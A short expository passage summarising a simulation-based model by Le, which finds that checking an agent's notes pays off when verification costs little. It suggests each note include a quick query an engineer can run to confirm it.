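Checking an agent's notes may also take much less effort than rediscovering what is in them. In Le's model, people escape the trap if they check the answers they receive and find out for themselves when an answer is wrong. Effort and benefit are measured on a scale where a right answer obtained without effort is worth 1. If finding out takes effort c, this strategy helps when checking takes less than c(1 − c), or 0.21 when c is 0.3. If checking then takes only 0.05, the average benefit rises from 0.70 to 0.93. Le has tested this only in simulations, but it suggests that each of an agent's notes should include a query that would show if the note is wrong and that an engineer can run in a minute.
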